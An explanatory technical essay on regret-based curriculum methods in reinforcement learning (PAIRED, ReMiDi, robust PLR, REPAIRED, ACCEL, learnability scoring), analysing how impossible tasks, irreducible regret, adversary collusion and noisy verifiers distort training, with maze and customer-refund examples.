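If the protagonist does as well as any policy could on every task, its regret is zero everywhere. The adversary then earns the same reward for a solvable task, such as a customer with a cracked kettle, as for an impossible one, such as a customer who demands a refund on an order that doesn't exist. Theorem 2 therefore allows an equilibrium in which the adversary writes only impossible tasks, and an excellent protagonist could end its training on nothing else.

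Before that point, exact regret gives some protection against impossible tasks. Under the first two premises of Theorem 1, a possible task that the protagonist fails gives the adversary a payoff of at least C, and an impossible task gives it less than C. So as long as the protagonist still fails a possible task, an adversary that maximises exact regret will not choose an impossible one. This argument, like Theorem 1, requires a protagonist that doesn't choose at random.

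The protection ends when the protagonist stops failing. In the first of the two games, once the protagonist has learned policy B, the adversary gets 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2, so its best choice is the task on which nobody can succeed. The same would happen in the refund shop if the developer subtracted 0.01 for every message the agent sent. An agent that perfectly served every customer who could be served but wrote ten messages about a nonexistent order would lose 0.10, while an agent that gave up sooner would lose less. Positive regret shows that some policy would have earned more, but unless all failures earn the same, that policy might also have failed.

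In practice, regret can filter out impossible tasks quite well. In the random mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse sometimes could not reach the cheese. All their regret-based methods, which keep a store of high-regret mazes for training, quickly removed these mazes from the store. Mead and colleagues did not rely on regret alone. They estimated it using a learned prediction of the agent's future reward, and an overoptimistic prediction could give an impossible maze a high score, so they set the score to zero for any maze the agent had never solved. This rule is easy to apply, but it also excludes solvable mazes that the agent has not solved yet.

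### Regret that no amount of learning removes

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to the two customers who write identical messages. In a pair of T-shaped mazes, the agent must turn left or right to reach a goal it cannot see. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. Both mazes are solvable, one by always turning left and the other by always turning right. But they look the same to the agent, so the best it can do against an adversary is toss a coin, for an expected return of 0. The best policy for each maze earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1 on both. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret, because the agent lacks the information it would need to reduce it. A simulated customer who withholds a fact the agent needs can produce the same effect.

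If the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0, an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, less than its regret of 1 on the T-mazes. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep building only T-mazes, each half the time. The agent already does as well as it can on those and never sees the mazes from which it could learn. Training stalls, although the agent's policy is a minimax regret policy. The decision rule depends only on the largest regret, so it ranks this agent equal to one that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and solves all the others.

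PAIRED's antagonist can't see the goal either, but it is scored on its best attempt, so lucky guesses raise its score. If each learner gets four attempts, the probability that at least one of the antagonist's 50-50 guesses is right is 15/16. The expected gap between its best return and the protagonist's average return is 0.875, nearly as large as the true regret.

The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved weakens for the same reason. When the agent can't observe the whole task, their bound includes an extra term, the irreducible regret gap. This is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve over all tasks, minus the smallest average regret any policy can achieve on the tasks the agent will meet in use. If the agent will meet only ordinary mazes, and some policy solves them perfectly, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. Those mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so the bound permits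 an agent that never solves one.

### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues propose to keep minimax regret but to go on after it has been satisfied. Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in rounds:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game.
2. Set aside the tasks that the adversary used, and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in them. A situation here means the whole sequence of observations and actions so far.
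3. Play the game again on the remaining tasks, letting the agent change its behaviour only in situations that are not fixed.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every task.

In the example, the first round fixes the coin toss at the T-junction. Ordinary mazes look different, so the agent is free to learn them in the next round. Beukman and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret over all tasks stays at its minimum across rounds, that regret on the tasks already set aside does not change, and that each new round either lowers the worst-case regret on the remaining tasks or leaves it the same. The agent may still do worse on those remaining tasks than the best achievable, because its fixed behaviour can stop it from doing better when a new task begins like an old one.

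They tested an approximate version, called ReMiDi, against a standard method that stores high-regret tasks and replays them. Both methods computed regret from the best return on each task, which was exact in the mazes and came from a trained policy on the robots. When half of the randomly generated mazes were T-mazes, the standard method trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi soon moved on to ordinary mazes and did better. The effect was weaker when the adversary could blank out the agent's observations. The standard method trained almost entirely on mazes with blanked-out observations, but its agent still solved many of the test mazes.

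The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some tasks the agent can see which lever that is, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. A blind guess then has an expected return of about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2. ReMiDi and the standard method both produced policies that satisfy minimax regret, and both guessed equally well when the answer was hidden, succeeding about once in 64 attempts. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose the correct lever, but the standard method's agent failed even though it only had to read off the answer.

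In tests on simulated robots, the adversary could choose between a walking task and a very high-stakes task that required guessing an unobservable action. Agents trained with the standard method scored −50 at walking with a four-legged "ant" and 67 with the hopper, while agents trained with ReMiDi scored 257 and 193.

Beukman and colleagues built all these experiments to contain irreducible regret, which they say had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every task. Another is that earlier methods estimated regret imprecisely, so they were less likely to settle on the tasks with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse. ReMiDi also has to determine whether the agent's current situation could have arisen in an earlier task. That was possible in these deterministic environments, but it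 would be much harder in conversation, where many different customers can open with the same message.

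## When the gap between the learners is not regret

The theorems about minimax regret compare the protagonist with the best available policy, but PAIRED's adversary is rewarded for the estimated gap between two learners that are still in training. The usual argument that the adversary will avoid impossible tasks doesn't account for this difference. Jiang and colleagues reason that an unsolvable maze has a maximum regret of zero, which discourages the adversary from building one. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) likewise says that regret gives unsolvable tasks a low priority, unlike random sampling. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* goes further, describing the antagonist as constraining the adversary to tasks that the antagonist can complete. The algorithm doesn't forbid impossible tasks, though; it only rewards the adversary less for them, if the argument holds.

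For the estimated gap, the argument needs four premises:

1. Both learners score the same on an impossible task, so the adversary earns zero.
2. On some possible task, the antagonist does better than the protagonist, so the adversary earns more than zero.
3. The adversary comes across such tasks during training and learns to build more of them.
4. Both learners face the same task, so the antagonist's success shows that the protagonist could have succeeded too.

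Developers also need the protagonist to learn from the tasks on which it trails the antagonist. Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Zero is not a penalty

PPO trains the adversary by making a choice more likely if it led to a better reward than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. If every maze earns zero, no reward differs from what was expected, so the adversary gets no signal to change. A reward of zero discourages sealed mazes only once the adversary has built other mazes that earned more.

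Dennis and colleagues may have run into this problem with an adversary design they abandoned. That adversary went through all 169 squares from top to bottom and left to right. On each square it could place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and placing the agent or the goal again moved it to the new square. In the mazes that were solved, the route averaged only about 2 steps. They attribute this to the many impossible mazes that the untrained adversary probably built, and they advise developers to check that an adversary acting at random can produce feasible tasks.

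They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it is probably incomplete. If the untrained adversary chose evenly among its four actions, about a quarter of the squares would become walls. Fifty random placements in the published design produce nearly the same density, and most mazes at that density are solvable. However, the start and the goal would each end up on the last square chosen for them, usually in the bottom row and about four squares apart on average. The 2-step routes may therefore come from an adversary that never learned to move the start and the goal apart. In both sealed mazes and very short ones, the two learners earn nearly equal returns, so the gap that determines the adversary's reward is close to zero.

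A cold start could be much worse in the refund shop. Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders with seven-digit numbers, and an untrained adversary makes up order numbers at random. Only one customer in 10,000 would have a real order. At thirty customers per batch, the adversary would produce a customer with a real order about once in 333 batches, and even then it would get no reward unless the antagonist did better than the protagonist.

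An actual penalty for impossible tasks would give the adversary something to learn from immediately, but the developer would have to know which tasks are impossible, which the antagonist was supposed to make unnecessary. Mead and colleagues can give a score of zero to mazes the agent has never solved because they use the score to compare mazes, so a maze that scores zero ranks below any maze with a positive score. PAIRED's adversary has to generate a better maze itself before it can learn that zero is a poor score.

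### Possible tasks that earn nothing

The estimated gap differs from regret by however much the antagonist falls short of the best available policy:

estimated gap = regret − (best available return − antagonist's return).

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a toaster, then realises she meant the kettle from another order and gives that order number instead. A good agent would refund only the kettle. If both learners refund the toaster as soon as they see the first order number, both fail. The protagonist's regret is 1, because it could have succeeded, but the adversary's reward is 0, because the antagonist failed too. The adversary would get the same reward for a customer whose order does not exist.

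With exact returns and a verifier that awards only 1 or 0, a positive gap proves that a task is possible, because the antagonist must sometimes succeed. A gap of zero can mean that the task is impossible, that both learners have mastered it, or that neither has learned it yet. An adversary that avoids tasks with no gap will therefore also avoid tasks that are possible but too hard for the current antagonist.

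This would matter less if the antagonist kept improving, but Gur and colleagues point out that it may get stuck. The adversary then can't help the protagonist improve any further.

The gap can also be too small to be useful before training has stalled. Gur and colleagues describe agents on the home page of a shopping website, where only one button among many elements leads to the account page. While exploring, both agents mostly collect small negative rewards within a narrow range. The task can be completed, but the adversary can learn almost nothing from the difference between two similar bad scores about how difficult to make the next page. The original PAIRED failed to learn in their web tasks, and Gur and colleagues think these near-equal early rewards are one reason. One of their remedies was to give the adversary a separate incentive to build simpler pages while the agents were doing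 badly.

### An antagonist that stays ahead

Even a large, genuine gap does not guarantee that the protagonist will learn. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found an example in a car-racing game. The adversary draws a closed track by choosing twelve control points, one at a time. Each learner sees the car from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns a reward for every new piece of track it drives over and loses a little reward at each time step.

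Early in training, the adversary found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist. After about two million steps the tracks became much simpler and the antagonist continued to do well on them, but the protagonist's returns levelled off. After five million steps the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

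None of these tracks was impossible, and the antagonist's success showed that the protagonist had real regret. The adversary had correctly followed its incentives by finding easy tasks that the protagonist failed. Regret is supposed to favour such tasks because the learner is close to solving them, but here the protagonist wasn't close enough for PPO to find the improvement. As long as the protagonist stayed behind the antagonist, the adversary could earn a steady reward from simple tracks and had little incentive to draw harder ones.

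The protagonist could gain by learning to drive, so this is not an equilibrium, and the theorem that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task does not apply. The theorem describes where training could settle if each network found its best response, but a network trained with PPO may stay far from its best response for millions of steps.

Mediratta and colleagues found a different failure in the mazes. The adversary's entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices, fell sharply, and its mazes became sparser. Many had no interior walls. When the adversary had a budget of 25 walls, the two learners earned almost the same returns during training, so it received little reward for its mazes, yet it had nearly stopped trying others. The adversary avoided impossible mazes but still produced a poor curriculum.

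They give three reasons why the adversary's learning problem is hard. Both learners keep changing, so the same maze can earn the adversary different rewards at different times. The adversary gets no reward until the maze is complete, which makes it hard to tell which of its many placements mattered. Finally, the number of possible mazes is enormous.

### Adding variety and copying the antagonist

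Mediratta and colleagues tested several changes to PAIRED. One was to give the adversary and both learners an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. Another was behavioural cloning, which trains one learner to choose actions with probabilities similar to the other's. In the one-way version the protagonist copies the antagonist, and in the two-way version each copies the other. Copying departs from the original game, where the protagonist never has access to the antagonist's solution.

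The table compares these versions on tracks and mazes not used in training. The car-racing figures are average returns on twenty tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The maze figures are average success rates across twelve test mazes, after training with a wall budget that was either fixed at 25 or varied between 0 and 60.

| Version | Car racing | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
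| PAIRED with no entropy bonus | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| One-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Competing method that replays stored tasks | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus helped everywhere. It raised the car-racing score from 26 to 498 without copying, so the protagonist could escape the trap without seeing how the antagonist drove. Copying was less reliable. Two-way copying with the bonus produced the best racing agent, but without the bonus it made the maze agents worse. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that in the 25-wall mazes the two learners were about equally good, so the antagonist had nothing to gain by copying the protagonist.

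Some of these improvements may be overstated. Mediratta and colleagues tried several strengths of entropy bonus and copying for the new versions, but left ordinary PAIRED at settings inherited from earlier work, with no bonus. They also chose settings using three of the twenty tracks and three of the twelve mazes that count towards the averages. The maze results come from only five training runs per version and vary a good deal between runs. When Dennis and colleagues tuned PAIRED for their transfer test, they selected an adversary with an entropy bonus of 0.1, so part of the repair restored something they had already found useful.

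Another experiment tests more directly whether the gap is a good score. Mediratta and colleagues replaced the adversary's neural network with a program that stores mazes, edits them at random and favours those with a large gap between the learners. Its agents succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 61% for an existing method that edits mazes in the same way but scores them using a single learner. They take this as a sign that scoring with a single learner selects better training mazes. However, when they added one-way copying to the gap-based version and used ten training runs per method, it reached 79% and the single-learner method reached 75%. It is unclear from this comparison which score is better, particularly because copying changes both how the protagonist learns and which mazes the program selects.

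### Collusion between the adversary and the antagonist

All these experiments gave both learners the same task. But in the failed robot experiment recounted by Dharna and colleagues, the adversary hindered the protagonist and helped the antagonist. They describe this as collusion, in which the adversary gives the antagonist trivial tasks and the protagonist impossible ones. An impossible task earns the adversary zero when both learners receive it, but giving it only to the protagonist and a trivial task to the antagonist earns the adversary the highest reward available.

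The formula for the gap shows why. If both learners face the same task θ, the most that the antagonist and the adversary can earn together is the largest value of

U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P),

which is the protagonist's largest regret. A harsher task may lower the protagonist's return, but it also limits what the antagonist can earn. If the adversary can give the antagonist task θ and the protagonist a different task θ′, the two can instead earn

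U^θ(π^A) − U^θ′(π^P).

If the antagonist and protagonist get different parameters, θ and θ′, the adversary can maximise each half of the gap separately. It picks the easiest θ for the antagonist and, like a minimax adversary, picks the θ′ that makes the protagonist's return as low as possible. In a maze task, the antagonist would start next to its goal and the protagonist would start in a maze whose goal is sealed off. Without discounting, the adversary would earn 0.996 every time, however good the protagonist became at navigation.

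A developer cannot solve this by preventing the antagonist and the adversary from cooperating, because Theorem 2 depends on their coordination. The adversary must choose a task that the protagonist handles badly, and the antagonist must handle that same task as well as possible. The two networks receive the same reward for this as for colluding. Only the rule that both learners get the same task separates the two kinds of cooperation.

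A reactive adversary arguably still obeys this rule if its whole way of responding to the robot's movements counts as a single task, since both learners face the same way of responding. If the adversary hinders the antagonist less because of how it moves, the protagonist could copy those movements and be hindered less too. On this reading, the gap is still regret and the theorems can still hold. But the protagonist would reduce its regret by learning whichever movements make the adversary hinder it less, which would be useless on a robot with no adversary attached.

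If the adversary could tell the learners apart by something other than their behaviour, such as a label in its input, copying the antagonist would not help the protagonist. The proof that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist works only if the protagonist can earn the antagonist's return by adopting its policy. With a label, the two learners could earn different returns with the same policy, and the gap would no longer measure anything the protagonist could improve.

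Dharna and colleagues report no measurements from the experiment. Their account is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### How noise rewards impossible tasks

The remaining premise, that an impossible task earns the adversary nothing, can be false when the score is noisy. It holds for a maze with a sealed goal, where every attempt scores exactly zero.

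Suppose the refund shop's verifier makes random mistakes and accepts one failed attempt in ten. A customer wants a refund on an order that does not exist, so neither learner can succeed. Each learner makes four attempts, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, as in PAIRED. The chance that the verifier wrongly accepts at least one of the antagonist's attempts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344. The protagonist's expected average score is 0.1. The adversary therefore receives an average reward of about 0.344 − 0.1 = 0.244 for an impossible task.

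The adversary can earn more for the impossible customer than for a useful task. Suppose the antagonist always serves a possible customer correctly, and the protagonist does so four times out of five. The verifier also accepts a tenth of the protagonist's failures, so the protagonist's recorded average is 0.82. The adversary then earns 0.18, which is less than it earns for the impossible customer.

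The size of the problem depends on how the program computes the gap. The table gives the adversary's average reward for the impossible customer under four rules, two of which use the floor at zero that Dennis and colleagues adopted.

| Rule | 1 attempt each | 4 attempts each | 16 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average minus average, floored at zero | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
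| Best minus average | 0 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Best minus average, floored at zero | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The verifier's mistakes favour each learner equally often, so they cancel in the long run when one learner's average is subtracted from the other's. Flooring the difference at zero stops them from cancelling. With one attempt each, the verifier wrongly accepts only the antagonist's attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the adversary earns 1. The verifier is just as likely to accept only the protagonist's attempt, but the floor turns the resulting −1 into 0, so the adversary earns 0.09 on average. More attempts bring both learners' averages closer to 0.1, but the error shrinks slowly.

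When the program uses the antagonist's best result, more attempts make the error larger. One success shows that a task is possible, but only if the success is real. If the verifier wrongly accepts one failure in ten, sixteen attempts at an impossible task have about an 81% chance of producing at least one false success. A developer who adds attempts to measure the gap more accurately would almost triple the reward for creating impossible customers.

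Like random mistakes, partial credit can cause this error. Failed attempts can then earn different amounts, and the best of several failures will usually beat the average failure. Lucky guesses inflate the gap on possible tasks in the same way, as they did in the T-shaped mazes with irreducible regret. By contrast, a verifier that always accepts the same wrong outcome creates no gap if both learners always produce that outcome, since both score 1.

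For n attempts each and a false-acceptance rate q on an impossible task, the adversary's average reward without the floor is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − q.

With four attempts, this peaks at 0.47 when q is about 0.37. If some impossible tasks confuse the verifier more than others, the adversary can raise its reward by looking for those tasks. This is a particular danger when the verifier has to judge a conversation. Averaging both learners' results and dropping the floor would remove this incentive, as long as the verifier's mistakes don't favour one learner. But it would also lower the adversary's reward for tasks that are possible but that the antagonist solves only occasionally.

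## REPAIRED and ACCEL: replaying and editing tasks with high estimated regret

Much of the trouble with PAIRED comes from training an adversary and an antagonist alongside the agent. A simpler method can generate tasks at random, store the ones that seem useful and give them to the agent again. REPAIRED adds such a store to PAIRED. ACCEL keeps the store, drops the antagonist and the trained adversary, and makes new tasks by editing old ones. Both methods use a score in place of true regret, so whether they avoid impossible tasks depends on the score's value when no policy can succeed.

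### Replaying stored tasks

The basic method is called prioritised level replay (PLR). It keeps a buffer of up to K past tasks, each with a score and a record of when the agent last attempted it. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to generate a new task or replay a stored one. If it replays, Jiang and colleagues give the probability of drawing each task as

P = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C.

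P_C measures staleness as the number of episodes since the agent last attempted the task, divided by the sum of that number over all stored tasks. P_S depends on the score, usually through its rank. The task with the i-th highest score has weight (1/i)^(1/β), and its P_S is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The setting ρ determines how much staleness counts, and a lower β concentrates replay on the top-ranked tasks.

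Suppose the refund shop has three stored customers, ranked first, second and third by score, and the agent last served them 10, 50 and 140 conversations ago. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the program replays them with probabilities of about 40%, 27% and 34%. The third customer has the lowest score but is replayed more often than the second, because that score describes the agent as it was 140 conversations ago.

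In the maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues stored 4,000 mazes and set both β and ρ to 0.3. With those settings, the top-ranked maze gets about 87% of the probability in P_S, and therefore more than 60% of all replays, until a new attempt changes its score. A maze with a mistakenly high score could take up a lot of training.

The program recalculates a task's score after every attempt. Once the buffer is full, a new task can enter only if it scores higher than the stored task with the lowest replay probability, which it then replaces.

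### Training on less data

Ordinary PLR trains the agent on both new and replayed tasks. Jiang and colleagues proposed a robust version that trains only on replayed tasks. The agent still attempts each new task once so that the program can score it, but this attempt does not change the agent's policy. If half of the episodes are replays, the agent learns from only half of its experience.

The argument for this uses the same game theory as PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues model PLR as a game in which a curator gives the agent the tasks with the highest regret and a generator gives it random tasks. Let p be the share of training that uses the curator's tasks, and suppose all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the permitted excess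 is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the agent trains only on the curator's tasks, p is 1 and the permitted excess is 0.

A version of their counterexample shows what random tasks can do. There are two special tasks, A and B, and a thousand ordinary ones.

| Policy | Task A | Task B | Each ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalist leaning towards A | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
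| Generalist leaning towards B | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

An agent that chooses evenly between the two specialists has a maximum regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But if half of its training tasks are random and the other half are split evenly between A and B, this agent's average reward is only about 0.25. An even mix of the generalists averages 0.26, so the agent learns that instead, and its maximum regret rises to 0.74. Training only on the curator's tasks removes the incentive to learn the generalist mix.

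The minimax regret agent in this example scores zero on all thousand ordinary tasks. A developer whose customers mostly have ordinary tasks would prefer the generalists, so the theorem supports robust PLR only for someone who cares about the worst case. The theorem also assumes that the curator has the exact regret of every task, but in practice it has only an estimate and can choose only among tasks that the generator has already produced.

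### How REPAIRED trains its two learners

REPAIRED stands for Replay-Enhanced PAIRED. It keeps PAIRED's adversary, protagonist and antagonist, and gives each learner its own buffer. Every round is one of two kinds, chosen at random:

- The adversary builds a new task, and both learners attempt it without updating their policies. The adversary trains on the estimated gap, and the program scores the task for each learner's buffer.
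- Each learner draws a task from its own buffer and trains on it with the ordinary reward. The adversary does not train.

The protagonist and the antagonist can therefore train on different tasks. This does not allow the collusion that Dharna and colleagues described, because the adversary is rewarded only in rounds where both learners attempt the same new task. Jiang and colleagues prove that the protagonist still has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium if the adversary and the curator both maximise exact regret. Mixing their tasks then adds no error, because both maximise the same quantity.

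They compared the methods on the eight test mazes, after training with 25 walls, and on the twenty Formula 1 tracks. Each figure is the average return over ten training runs.

| Method | Mazes | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Replay improved PAIRED greatly, with statistically significant gains in both settings. Among the mazes, the average return rose from 0.0 to 0.6 on a version of 16 Rooms but fell from 0.3 to 0.1 on Labyrinth. REPAIRED still only matched random sampling in the mazes and did worse than it in car racing.

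Robust PLR produced better agents than REPAIRED in both settings, which is stronger evidence against the trained adversary. Both methods train only on replayed tasks, but robust PLR fills its buffer from a random generator, while REPAIRED fills its buffers from an adversary rewarded for the gap. The result may be partly because REPAIRED's adversary trains in only some of the rounds, so it learns even more slowly than PAIRED's. Using an adversary also takes longer. Reaching 250 million steps in the mazes took about 100 hours with PLR and 160 hours with PAIRED or REPAIRED.

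Robust PLR averaged 0.7 in the mazes when Jiang and colleagues trained it for twice as long, which gave it as many policy updates as ordinary PLR. They caution that random search, which worked well in these domains, may fail when there are many more parameters to set and useful tasks are rarer.

### ACCEL: editing tasks instead of inventing them

Random search cannot build on what it finds. If it produces a maze with one useful corridor, it still generates the next maze from scratch. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) to fix this. ACCEL has no trained adversary, although its name suggests one, and no antagonist. It has one agent, a buffer like PLR's and a program that makes small random changes to tasks, so its "regret" is a score computed from a single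 learner's attempts.

In the mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a high-scoring maze from the buffer and train the agent on it.
2. Add or remove a few walls, or move the goal.
3. Let the agent attempt the edited maze without training on it, and compute a score.
4. Store the edited maze if its score is high enough.

The program also occasionally scores a fresh maze from the generator. Mazes start easy and grow more complex because edited mazes can be edited again. A wall survives only if the maze containing it scores well for the current agent. ACCEL uses this score to keep tasks at a suitable difficulty, whereas earlier evolutionary methods needed hand-made limits. POET, for example, kept only obstacle courses on which the walker's return was between 50 and 300.

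After 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million steps, ACCEL's agents succeeded in nearly all attempts on the test mazes, while robust PLR's succeeded in less than 80%. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. In a walking task, ACCEL reached obstacle courses about as complex as POET's using less than 0.05% as many simulated steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues also extend robust PLR's minimax regret result to ACCEL, again assuming that the method has reached equilibrium.

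Editing relies on small changes to a task making small changes to its regret. This often fails at the boundary between possible and impossible tasks, where one extra wall can seal a corridor. In the refund shop, a useful customer who mixes up two orders becomes impossible to serve if an edit changes one digit of the order number and the verifier still requires a refund. ACCEL scores each edited task before the agent trains on it, so this customer wastes only one conversation if the score is low. If the score is high, the agent trains on the impossible customer and the program edits it further, mostly producing more impossible customers.

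### What an impossible task scores

PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy. This estimate, V(s), predicts the return that the agent will earn from situation s onwards. PLR and ACCEL get their scores by comparing such predictions with what happens. The error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when things go better than predicted. For an attempt lasting T steps, the positive value loss is

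(1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 ).

The inner sum adds the errors from step t onwards, weighting later ones less at a rate set by λ. Taking the maximum with zero discards every step from which the agent did worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate of regret is highly biased, because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

Their second score, called Maximum Monte Carlo, is

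(1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) ),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the task. The agent's own best attempt takes the place of the antagonist.

Every reward in a sealed maze is zero, so R_max is also zero and both scores depend only on the predictions. The table shows four cases, using the maze settings γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95 and an attempt that fails after 250 steps.

| Predicted return during the attempt | Positive value loss | Maximum-return score |
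|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 throughout | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 for 50 steps, then 0.6 until time runs out | 0.02 | −0.52 |
| −0.05 throughout | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In this maze, the maximum-return score is the negative of the average prediction. It is zero only if the predictions average zero, although Mead and colleagues write that impossible tasks necessarily score zero. Overoptimism, the more natural mistake on a maze that looks normal, pushes the score below zero and makes the program less likely to replay the maze. The score is positive only if the average prediction is below zero, a return that no agent could earn here.

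Positive value loss, by contrast, counts a jump in predicted value as a positive error. In the third row, the prediction jumps when the agent enters a passage that looks like the way to a goal. The negative error comes 200 steps later, when time runs out, and the weighting reduces it to almost nothing. A sealed maze that repeatedly causes such jumps could therefore keep a positive score until the value estimate improves.

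For comparison, take a maze that the agent solves in 50 steps half the time, with the outcome uncertain until the last step. If the predictions are accurate, its positive value loss is about 0.14 after a success and zero after a failure. This maze usually scores higher than the sealed one, but it can score lower just after a failure. Its maximum-return score is above 0.4 once the agent has solved it.

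A solvable maze that the agent has never solved also has an R_max of zero, so the maximum-return score does not distinguish it from a sealed one. PAIRED's estimated gap has the same problem when the antagonist fails.

Verifier errors do more damage. The refund shop's verifier wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten, including attempts to serve the customer whose order does not exist. After the first false success with this customer, R_max stays at 1 while the prediction settles near 0.1, so the customer scores about 0.9. A customer whom the agent serves correctly half of the time scores about 0.5. In PAIRED, with four attempts per learner, the same impossible customer earned the adversary 0.24. The maximum-return score is worse because it keeps the best result across all attempts, and each replay is another chance of a false success.

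### Learnability as a rival to regret

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines how well these approximations work and proposes an alternative that does not estimate regret. According to Mead and colleagues, who build on its findings, both scores favour tasks the agent already solves most of the time, so the agent trains on tasks that are too easy.

With perfect information, the formulas would not favour easy tasks. Suppose the verifier awards 1 or 0 and the agent succeeds on a task with probability p. After the agent's first success, an exact maximum-return score at the start of the task is 1 − p. This equals the true regret if some policy always succeeds, and it is highest for tasks that the agent rarely solves. The bias towards easy tasks must therefore have another cause, such as inaccurate predictions or hard tasks that the agent has not yet solved.

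Rutherford and colleagues instead score tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half of the time and is zero for tasks that it always or never solves. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, generates many random tasks, estimates p for each and trains the agent on those with the highest learnability.

| Success rate | Regret, if some policy always succeeds | Learnability |
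|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Learnability gives the same score to a task the agent nearly always solves and one it nearly always fails, while regret ranks them far apart. The minimax regret theorems therefore do not cover an agent trained on tasks chosen for learnability. But such an agent often succeeds and often fails on its training tasks, and PPO needs both outcomes to tell good actions from bad ones.

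Learnability is also more robust to an unreliable verifier. If the verifier accepts one in ten failed attempts, the impossible customer has a learnability of 0.09, lower than that of any customer whose recorded success rate is between 10% and 90%. But if the verifier accepts half of all failed attempts, the impossible customer gets the highest possible score.

The main drawback is the number of attempts required. If the true success rate is 10%, four attempts all fail about 66% of the time, and the task then gets a score of zero. In their experiments, Mead and colleagues screened 25,000 random mazes at a time, kept the best 1,000 and repeated the search every 100 policy updates.

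### Looking for the point where the agent went wrong

Mead and colleagues criticise the two older scores for rewarding the wrong events. Positive value loss rises when the agent does better than predicted, although a hard task is more likely to make it do worse. The maximum-return score needs at least one very good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest tasks. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), is designed to identify places where the agent had good prospects and lost them.

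Suppose the predicted return is 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.7 at a junction, where the agent takes a wrong turn and fails. If the maze is deterministic and the predictions are correct, another policy could repeat the same steps to the junction and earn 0.7 from there. Ignoring discounting, the agent's regret is at least 0.4. In general,

regret ≥ max_t [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{t−1}r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t) ] − V(s₀).

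The score used in training applies a similar comparison at every step, over stretches of different lengths, and averages the results.

The inequality fails if the value estimate is too high. On the sealed maze where the prediction rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the estimated regret would be about 0.4, although the true regret is zero. Mead and colleagues give never-solved mazes a score of zero to catch such cases. The maximum-return score can do without this rule because an overestimate lowers the score. If the verifier is unreliable, though, one false success would exempt a maze from the rule.

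They also returned to a trained adversary with DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), which builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in squares only when they come into view. The adversary receives rewards throughout the episode, so it can learn much more easily which walls mattered. It reacts to what the agent does, but it can't favour an antagonist because DEGen has only one learner.

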